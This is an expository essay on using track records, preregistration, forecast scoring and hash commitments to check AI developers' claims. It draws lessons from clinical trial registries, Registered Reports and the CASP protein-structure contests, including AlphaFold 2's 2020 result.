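# Track Records and Preregistered Predictions as Checks on AI Developers' Claims

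## What makes a claim checkable after the fact

AI developers often make public claims, such as that a new model answered 90% of the questions on a test, that it is safe enough to release, or that AI will write most software within a year. Customers, investors and regulators act on these claims, often long before anyone outside the company can test them. Track records and preregistration can help outsiders check these claims later. A track record is the complete set of a forecaster's past predictions and their outcomes, including the misses. Preregistration means recording a prediction or an analysis plan, with a verifiable date, before anyone knows the result. How much either one helps depends on the kind of claim and on how much the developer lets other people see.

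### What outsiders cannot see

Claims about present capability can be hard to check, even though the model exists and people can use it. Most rest on a score from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The score is misleading if the questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, and only someone with access to that data can rule this out. The score also depends on settings that companies often don't publish, such as the wording of the prompts and the number of attempts the model got.

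Outsiders checking a published score may not be using the model that was tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models over the internet. All nine give their models dated or versioned names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it now serves is the one in its safety documents. From May 2024 on, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" available but replaced the model behind it several times. Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that may discourage outside testing.

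*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive statements (the model refused 94% of harmful requests) from normative ones (the model is safe enough to release). To judge a normative claim, an outsider needs the score, the threshold and the reasons for the threshold. For example, a company might report that outside testers found no dangerous "uplift", meaning no worrying amount of extra help for someone trying to build a weapon. According to the paper, developers almost never publish the test protocol behind such a claim or the rationale for the threshold. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of prompts that draws weapons advice out of a model is itself hazardous, but it still keeps outsiders from checking the claim. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had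 a public technical report, an updated risk assessment and two independent evaluations, and outsiders still could not reproduce the safety results.

A claim about future timelines can't be tested when it is made. An executive's forecast might be unusually well informed, since the developer may have unreleased models and knows how much computing power its researchers use and how much of its code AI already writes. It might also be a sales pitch, and outsiders can't yet tell which. But these claims can end up the easiest to settle, because outsiders can check them once the date arrives, even if the company discloses nothing. The exception is a forecast about the company's internal numbers, which stay hidden after the deadline.

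### How much developers disclose

The broadest measurement of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products run.) They check each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the latest edition, of December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave 13 companies an average of 40.69 points. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The indicators that matter most for checking claims came out like this:

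| What the company disclosed about its flagship model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests run before release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the risk tests | 1 |
| Computing power used, research included | 2 |

So nearly everyone publishes a score and almost nobody publishes the means of checking it.

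The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop alone doesn't show a collapse in openness, because the index also changed. The 2025 edition has 55 entirely new indicators and kept only 9 of the old ones unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several indicators stricter. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of approached companies that agreed to file a report fell from 74% to 30%, and that the researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies that did not.

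In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) made a like-for-like comparison for one part of the market, models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. They scored 41 releases on 24 of the index's indicators, all about how developers train the base model, and compared each release with its predecessor in the same family. Disclosure fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's releases went from 6 points to 3. None of the 41 releases met the indicator on overlap with test questions, though developers that measured overlap for only a few benchmarks got no credit. The sample is hand-picked and leaves out models that companies keep entirely to themselves, so it supports only the modest conclusion that disclosure does not automatically increase from one release to the next.

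### Five conditions

Even when a developer discloses little, a claim can be checkable if the claim and its context meet certain conditions, five of which cover most of what is needed.

1. Fixed wording and date. The claimant publishes exact words and cannot quietly change them. "Version 2.1 scores 80% on this test as of 3 March" qualifies; "our best model leads the field" does not.
2. Resolution criteria, meaning a rule, written in advance, for which observation makes the claim true or false. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers who planned to test future models defined beforehand which ones would count: mid-tier conversational models from four named companies, released after the plan's date and listed on the marketplace OpenRouter.
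3. A complete record. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, had predicted that 60–90% of the obligations in one article of the EU's AI Act would pass their filter; they measured 39.3%, and they printed the miss next to two predictions that held.
4. An independent adjudicator, the person or body that applies the criteria and declares the outcome. Here a counterexample is handier: Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, describes making predictions every year and going back to grade them, so the forecaster and the judge are the same.
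5. A consequence for being wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to stop accepting a safety claim as grounds for a release decision when its authors will not show the evidence even to confidential reviewers.

People most often overlook the third condition. Benaich's announcement of the 2026 edition names three past predictions, all of which came true. That is normal for an announcement, but readers can't work out the hit rate from it. Publishing only the results or predictions that turned out well is selective reporting, and it can mislead readers even when every sentence is true.

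### Preregistration

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) bases its case for preregistration on the difference between prediction and what it calls postdiction. A researcher making a prediction has an idea and then tests it on new observations, while one making a postdiction sees the observations first and then comes up with an idea that fits them. Science needs both, but presenting a postdiction as a prediction does damage. Researchers can easily do this in good faith because of hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one had known it all along.

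If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses where there is no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one looks like a discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer does something similar when it runs a model on 20 benchmarks and reports only the three where the model beat its rivals. A reader who sees only those three can't tell that the other 17 were run.

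Preregistration stops researchers from choosing their analysis after they see the results. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan in a repository where others can find it before they see any outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. Public registries apply the same idea to clinical trials. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates registering a prediction from registering an analysis plan. A forecast that AI will pass some exam by 2028 is a prediction. For a benchmark score, the analysis plan matters more, because the developer could otherwise choose the model version, prompts, attempts and grading to suit the result.

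Preregistration may not cure hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026), who asked 351 researchers presenting conference posters how expected their results had seemed. They found no relation between the answers and whether the researchers had preregistered (a correlation of −.01). This is one study based on self-reports, but it somewhat weakens the usual psychological argument for preregistration. It matters less for judging companies, because an outsider can compare the result with a dated text without relying on the claimant's memory.

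AI research has been slow to adopt preregistration. Its publication venues do not require it, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), though proposals are appearing. For example, the checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan made before the test is built.

### Writing a prediction down and registering it

A company that records a prediction in its own notebook or on its own blog can backdate it or change it later. In a registry, a third party records when each entry arrived and prevents silent edits.

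Even a third party's date proves only that the text existed by then, not that the claimant didn't yet know the result. AI makes this problem worse because experiments are so easy to rerun that a researcher can try many plans and then register the one that worked. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore has researchers attest that they have not begun collecting data. Lying would then do more damage to their reputation, but the attestation doesn't guarantee that they are telling the truth.

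*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* registered its protocol with AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, then tested it on six models released afterwards. Outside researchers had no access to those models at the time of registration, so the models' results could hardly have influenced the protocol. This safeguard is much weaker for developers, because a company that registers a prediction about its next model may have been running that model internally for months. Its registration needs a further check, such as a holdout set of test questions that someone else has kept from the developer.

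### Scoring forecasts

Many forecasts come as probabilities, and a single outcome rarely shows a probability to be right or wrong. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it fails to happen, that is no disgrace. The usual solution is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

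Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a lab will release a new model by June, 70% that the model will pass a certain exam, and 20% that a regulator will block it. The lab releases the model, the model fails the exam, and the regulator does nothing. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Their average is 0.18, where lower is better, and saying 50% throughout would have scored 0.25. If the forecaster omits the exam prediction, the average of the other two is 0.025, which makes the record look much better than it was.

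Squaring the error means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the true chance is q and states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A flat "this will happen by 2027" amounts to stating 100%, so it scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't.

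Calibration is a related but separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. If 30% of some class of events happen, saying 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect. Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts, so four dated predictions from an executive are too few. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to ten independent events, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time.

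### Hash commitments and selective reveal

A forecaster sometimes has good reason to keep a prediction secret until the event. The prediction might reveal a product launch or a security weakness, or it might be the answer to a problem that AI systems are still trying to solve. A hash commitment lets the forecaster publish proof of the prediction now and the prediction itself later. *Trust but Verify* (2021) compares this to handing over a locked box. The commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters called a fingerprint.

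1. The forecaster writes the prediction and adds a random string, called a salt.
2. The forecaster runs prediction and salt together through the hash function and publishes the fingerprint in a place where a third party records the date.
3. After the event, the forecaster publishes the prediction and the salt.
4. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare fingerprints. If they match, the text has not changed since the forecaster committed to it.

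The salt matters because predictions are often guessable. Without it, if the text could only be "yes" or "no", a reader could hash both words and see which fingerprint matched.

The proof also works only if nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint under the chosen function. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) describes the Nostradamus attack, which exploits functions that lack this property. The forger publishes a fingerprint, waits for the event, writes down the result, and then computes filler text that gives the whole document the published fingerprint. In November 2007 three cryptographers used a Sony PlayStation 3 to "predict" the winner of the 2008 US presidential election this way. They could do it because they chose MD5, an old function that was already broken.

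Even with a sound hash function, someone can cheat by committing to many contradictory predictions and later revealing only the correct one. For example, ten yes-or-no questions about AI in the coming year have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a laptop can produce a fingerprint for each in well under a second. One set will be right on all ten questions. In December, its author can reveal that set and keep the other 1,023 hidden. The revealed prediction will pass every verification step because its date is genuine and its fingerprint matches.

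A registry has to count entries as well as date them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a design that partly does this. The server signs a receipt for each commitment, which records when the server registered it, the time the committer stated, and counts of the activity under the committer's key (the cryptographic identity that signs the entries). If a committer reveals one accurate prediction and the count is 1,024, a reader can suspect that it was picked from many attempts. But a committer could use a new key for every entry, so the count means little unless the registry also knows who holds the key, and the design makes its identity check optional. The design also limits the committer's choice of what to reveal. A public source of random numbers selects the items to open, and anything the committer opens voluntarily carries a separate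 label.

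## Clinical trial registries and Registered Reports

Medicine has more experience than any other field with registries that researchers are required to use. A drug company is also in much the same position as an AI developer, because it tests its own product, learns the results first, and earns more if the public sees only the good ones.

### How registration became compulsory

ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, was created under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Modernization Act of 1997, which required sponsors (the companies, universities or other bodies responsible for trials) to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The site opened in 2000, but many sponsors entered little or nothing. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children.

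Three months later the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its members' journals would consider a trial for publication only if the sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolling from July 2005, and sponsors of trials already under way had until September 2005 to register them. The registry had to be free to read, open to all sponsors and run by a non-profit body, and at the time only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified.

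Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 registered studies in May and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73% in five months. Journal editors could enforce registration without fines by refusing to publish unregistered trials, because sponsors need the leading journals to reach doctors. AI has no equivalent gatekeeper, since a developer can announce a benchmark score to customers on its own website.

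Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register most trials of FDA-regulated products beyond the earliest phase and to post the results. A 2016 regulation filled in the details. These requirements apply even if the product never reaches the market, and the National Law Review notes that they cover negative results as well as positive ones.

### What a trial must enter, and when

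The most important entry is the primary outcome, the measurement the researchers will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within five years. Secondary outcomes are the other measurements they plan to report.

| Deadline | What the sponsor must do |
|---|---|
| Before the first participant enrols (journal editors) or within 21 days afterwards (US law) | Enter the purpose, design, treatments, eligibility rules, planned number of participants, key dates, and primary and secondary outcomes with the time of each measurement |
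| At least once a year, and within 30 days for some changes, such as a halt in recruitment | Update the entry |
| Within one year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome | Submit results, including how many participants dropped out, the figures for each outcome, and harmful events |

Sponsors can certify a delay of up to two more years in some cases, for instance while a product awaits its first approval.

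A sponsor can change a registry entry at any time, including the primary outcome, but the registry keeps every earlier version with its date, and anyone can compare the versions. This suits research better than a ban on edits, because trials often change for good reasons, such as when a measuring device proves unreliable or too few patients enrol.

A registry can't ensure that its entries are precise, so a sponsor can register a trial without committing itself to much. Zarin and colleagues found that 76% of the studies companies registered between May and October 2005 had an entry in the primary outcome field, but some entries were much more specific than others. An entry such as "improvement in symptoms" lets a researcher choose the symptom scale and the week of measurement later.

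### Large heart trials before and after 2000

If registration stops researchers from picking a flattering outcome after seeing the results, positive results should become rarer once registration is compulsory. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for this pattern in trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They searched grant databases for every large trial (more than $500,000 a year in direct costs) between 1970 and 2012 that tested a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease in adults. They found 55 and recalculated each trial's result on its primary outcome, using the same statistical standard for all.

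Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, meaning one larger than chance would readily produce. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their headline measure after seeing the data, about half of the 25 trials could have appeared successful, which is not far from the old rate.

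Kaplan and Irvin considered other changes around 2000 that might explain the drop in positive results. Tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause, because 64% of the later trials used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Company funding is also unlikely, because it should have pushed results upwards, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some company funding or free medication. Journals' preference for positive findings probably had little effect, because the institute publishes nearly all its trials of this size. Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule out two other explanations. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also taken a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, and it may pick questions whose answers are in doubt. They say their design can't establish cause.

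A further problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials in their data were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Those trials were registered before publication, but many could not have been registered before they enrolled patients. Late registration can still commit researchers to an outcome, particularly if nobody has yet seen which patients got the drug, but it is a weaker safeguard than registration before enrollment, which journal editors later required.

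The 8% is also unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 (28%) of 120 very large trials across medicine significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably accounts for some of the 49-percentage-point fall in the heart trials, but it should not be credited with all of it.

### Outcomes switched in leading journals

Researchers can register one outcome and publish another, a practice called outcome switching that readers can't detect from the paper alone. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol (the full trial plan) dated before the trial began. If they found none, they used the last version of the registry entry from before the start. They then searched the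 paper for every planned outcome, which took between one and seven hours per trial.

They counted a change as correct reporting if the authors declared it. Even so, the papers correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Authors also added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without saying they were new.

In 58 of the 67 trials (87%) the team found something that needed correcting, and they sent the journal a letter each time.

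| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |

One missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count toward the 87%, so the figure sounds worse than it is. It is more worrying that 13 trials (19%) left at least one planned primary outcome out of the paper entirely. The team did not judge whether the switches made the treatments look better, but they cite an earlier systematic review that found eight studies that had examined this. In those studies, the switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

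Editors at *Annals* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that early registry entries are often vague or out of date. The complaint about vagueness has some force. For one *Annals* trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A researcher with several sets to choose from can point to whichever matches the paper, which is a good reason to have a single authoritative entry. But an outdated entry doesn't excuse an undeclared change, because readers need the old entry to see that something changed. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although the trial reports they published had included new ones.

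The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could make the comparison themselves, but very few will spend up to seven hours on it. The editors' committee had made registration compulsory, but journals had not assigned anyone to read the registrations. Economics had the same problem. According to *Reproducibility*, the *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking* required authors to deposit their data, but a 2006 check found entries for only 68 of the 266 articles that needed them.

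### Missing results and missing fines

Goldacre and colleagues could compare papers with plans only where a paper existed. The 2007 law is meant to address trials whose results never appear, and because nearly all of these trials are in one registry, the missing results can be counted. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) counted them in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, which covered the 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% of them and at any time for 64%. The median submission came 424 days after the trial's completion, 59 days past the deadline. On-time reporting did not improve over the period. The odds of compliance were about three times higher for companies than for universities and other non-government sponsors, and sponsors that ran many trials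 were far more likely to comply than those that ran few.

Reporting had improved somewhat by 2026, though the exact amount is unknown. DeVito and colleagues had found that 36% of trials had no results. In April 2026, the FDA put the share at 29.6%, counting only trials it considered highly likely to fall under the law. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA gave no period for this figure. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* reports a share of 21.5% from an independent tracking tool. Some of the improvement may just be sponsors posting overdue results from old trials, which raises the share with results even if no more trials are reporting on time.

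The penalties look severe on paper. The FDA first sends a pre-notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to respond. If the results still don't arrive, it can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance. After another 30 days, the sponsor may owe up to $10,000 a day, which the government adjusts for inflation. A company that ignored a notice for a year past that grace period could owe about $3.65 million.

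The FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to a count given in April in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). In July, the table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page still listed eight formal notices and no fines. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial transparency, says the agency has never imposed one.

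Enforcement of reporting rules can be slow. Duchesnay, a Canadian company, tested its drug Diclegis for nausea in pregnant adolescents. In June 2022 it entered results in the registry's system but never completed the submission. The FDA sent Duchesnay a pre-notice nearly four years later, in March 2026, and sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma that October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

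TranspariMED blames the FDA's weak enforcement on the drafting of the law, which forces staff to search each trial's files to establish whether the duty to report results applies. In March 2026 the agency tried a less laborious approach and emailed more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials, asking them to check their own records. TranspariMED, which had proposed the idea, expects hundreds of results to appear. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led a petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".

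People also disagree about why results go missing. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that companies were suppressing unfavourable trials "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, say that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibility. The comparison between companies and universities gives them some support, as do the figures in Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Of the trials completed in France in 2021, registries had results within three years for 69% of those run by private sponsors and only 21% of those run by public ones, though public hospitals have much less to gain from hiding a bad result. But a company that reports nine trials out of ten may still be withholding the one most damaging to its product.

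The FDA's formal notices do seem to get sponsors to comply. UAEM, a campaign group that obtained the agency's correspondence through freedom of information requests, says they have been highly successful. But counting the two letters from October, the FDA has sent only about one for every 300 trials on its March mailing list, so a sponsor that does nothing will probably hear nothing more. Much of the pressure has come from outsiders. Because the FDA does not publicly track compliance, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, ranks sponsors by name and displays the fines that the government could have collected.

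### Registered Reports

Even a perfect registry leaves a journal free to reject a dull result, and researchers who expect a rejection may never write the paper. Registered Reports remove that incentive. The neuroscience and psychology journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. It works like this:

1. The researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect the data.
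2. Reviewers criticise the plan while the researchers can still change it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan. This promise is an in-principle acceptance.
4. The researchers register the plan, run the study and submit the complete paper. Reviewers compare it with the plan, and any additional analyses appear under a separate label.

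Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers drawn at random from articles whose authors said they tested a hypothesis. Authors reported support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Registered Reports and standard papers may not have tested the same kinds of hypothesis. A researcher who doubts an idea has good reason to choose a Registered Report, which journals will publish even if the result is negative. More than half of the Registered Reports were also replications, and people often repeat an earlier study because they suspect it is wrong. But original Registered Reports supported their hypotheses only about half the time, so replications explain little of the gap. Choice of hypothesis might explain more, but nobody has assigned studies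 to the two formats at random to find out.

It can't explain the 96%, though. Suppose a fraction t of the hypotheses that researchers test are true. Let power be the chance that a study detects a true effect, and let false ones pass 5% of the time. Then:

Share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

If every hypothesis were true, the share of papers reporting support would equal the studies' power. Psychologists commonly aim for 80% power and many studies fall well short of it, so even then at most about 80% of papers should report support. For the Registered Reports, a 44% share with 90% power gives t = (0.44 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 46%, where t is the share of hypotheses that are true. That is a believable rate for people testing uncertain ideas. The calculation is rough because it assumes one test per hypothesis, and authors who run several tests have more chances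 to claim support. Registration is supposed to limit that freedom, however. The ordinary literature must be losing negative results through journals rejecting them, researchers not submitting them, or flexible analysis.

Preregistration appears to do less when the journal hasn't promised to publish the results. In *Preregistration in Practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered group, but found neither. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which make true effects easier to detect and may have hidden some reduction in false positives. Still, the contrast with Registered Reports suggests that much of their drop in positive results comes from journals deciding to publish before anyone knows the results.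 An AI evaluator could make the same commitment by agreeing, before seeing a model's score, to publish it.

### Reading the registration

A study of preregistration itself is an awkward example of a registration that did not match the paper. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported on four laboratories that discovered 16 new effects and then repeated each other's experiments. The repeats found a significant effect in the expected direction 86% of the time, far more often than in earlier replication projects. The team, which included Brian Nosek, first author of *The Preregistration Revolution*, credited large samples, open methods and preregistration, and stated that they had preregistered their analyses.

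Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the registrations in the project's public files with the paper. The laboratories had registered their individual experiments, but Bak-Coleman and Devezer found no registration for the analysis behind the paper's main claim, that these methods had produced high replicability. The project's original plan was about a different question, whether effects shrink as researchers repeat a study.

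*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, ten months after publishing it. The editors cited the missing preregistration and said the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The paper contained an incorrect statement about preregistration when the journal's reviewers approved it. The authors accepted the retraction because of that error but disputed the editors' other concerns.

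## Blind prediction in protein folding: the CASP contests

Registration protects readers only if somebody later compares the results with the plan. Since 1994, scientists who predict the shapes of proteins have had a contest in which predictions are always checked against results. Every two years, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) gives competing teams proteins whose structures nobody has published yet, collects their predictions by a deadline, and has independent scientists score them.

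A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take years, so they have long tried to compute it. In the early 1990s several groups seemed to be making rapid progress. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reports that the methods did much worse in real use, and that some of the successes may have been postdictions, made by predictors who already knew the structures. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists started CASP to find out how good the methods were. In the first round, predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random.

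### How a round works

Laboratories tell CASP's organisers about structures they have solved but not released, or are about to solve. The organisers publish only the amino acid sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to return a predicted structure, and automatic servers have 72 hours. The organisers then pass the predictions and the experimental structures to assessors, who see group numbers instead of names. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the categories they judge and tells participants not to contact them. All predictions and scores become public.

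The secrecy depends on the laboratories keeping their data out of papers, preprints and talks until the deadline passes. CASP has also arranged for the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, to hold back any entry marked as a CASP target, currently for eight weeks. The targets therefore work as a holdout set. A system may still have learned from related proteins, so the organisers grade each target's difficulty by how closely it resembles known structures.

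CASP also limits a team's ability to make many predictions and reveal only the best one. A team can submit up to five models of a target, but it must label one as its first choice. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, which covers part of the 2024 round, the top groups' lead shrank when assessors counted only first choices. Those groups had produced the best models but were not much better than their rivals at identifying them.

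### The score

CASP's main score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far each residue, meaning each amino acid in the chain, is from its true position. The distances are in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. GDT_TS averages the percentages of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

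Suppose a protein has ten residues, and the prediction misses their true positions by 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 3.1, 3.6, 6.5 and 12 ångströms. Four residues are within 1 ångström, six within 2, eight within 4 and nine within 8. The score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5 out of 100.

The older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares the errors, so one bad residue can dominate the result. If the last residue were off by 30 ångströms instead of 12 and the others were unchanged, the deviation would roughly double, from 4.6 to 9.9, while GDT_TS would stay at 67.5. GDT_TS can therefore distinguish a model that is partly right from one that is wrong everywhere.

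By Lupas and colleagues' rough guide, a score around 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. Nobody has fixed the exact score at which a prediction becomes as good as an experiment. Lupas and colleagues put it at about 95. The organisers' report on the 2020 round, by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, uses 90, because experimental structures contain errors and scores for even the easiest targets in earlier rounds had peaked near 90.

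### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018 and won, although its system, AlphaFold, produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. In 2020 it returned with a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, which the assessors knew only as group 427.

At a meeting in August 2020, Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that group 427 was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, could test this with a protein from a heat-loving microbe. They had held X-ray data on it for almost ten years without being able to work out its structure. X-ray measurements lack some of the information needed to reconstruct a shape, but a sufficiently accurate model can supply it. The organisers made the protein a target. Nobody knew its structure, so nobody could have leaked it. AlphaFold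 2's models were good enough to solve the structure, and other teams' models were poor substitutes.

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS across all targets was 92.4. It reached 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 scored units (whole proteins or parts of them), and another group beat it on only four. CASP also ranks groups by z-score, the number of standard deviations a group scores above the average on a target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives the total z-scores, and *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* identifies the runner-up as BAKER, the biochemist David Baker's group. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares several leading methods on TM-score, another similarity measure, which runs from 0 to 1.

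| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | BAKER |
|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| Average TM-score, 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, 23 hardest targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |

DeepMind's rivals were also improving. Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021), in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, found that the second-best method of 2020 beat DeepMind's 2018 method, the best of that year. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had followed the contest closely, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s.

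CASP held its 2020 conference online from 30 November to 4 December, and Moult closed it by saying that the structure prediction problem for single protein chains was solved. Outsiders then knew little about how AlphaFold 2 worked beyond what DeepMind's John Jumper had said in a talk. In May 2021, Lupas and colleagues could still describe the method only "to the extent revealed", but they agreed that it could predict the structures of most proteins that fold. DeepMind published the full method and the code in July 2021, more than seven months after the conference.

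This is the clearest case of outsiders confirming a developer's capability claim without knowing the method. The answers weren't public, so outsiders could rule out contamination without seeing DeepMind's training data. CASP had chosen the targets and had used the score for two decades, so they didn't have to trust DeepMind's choice of test.

DeepMind didn't enter an automatic server, so the contest tested its team and software together, with up to three weeks for each target. The experimental structures used for scoring were imperfect. For one of the two lowest-scoring targets that laboratories had solved by nuclear magnetic resonance, the best predictions fitted the raw data better than the laboratory's structure did. When predictions are this accurate, a mismatch could be due to an error in either the prediction or the experimental structure.

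### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The paper outlined the algorithm but came without working code. Outsiders could use a free website, but it limited daily predictions and accepted only a short list of small molecules, so drug researchers couldn't try their own compounds.

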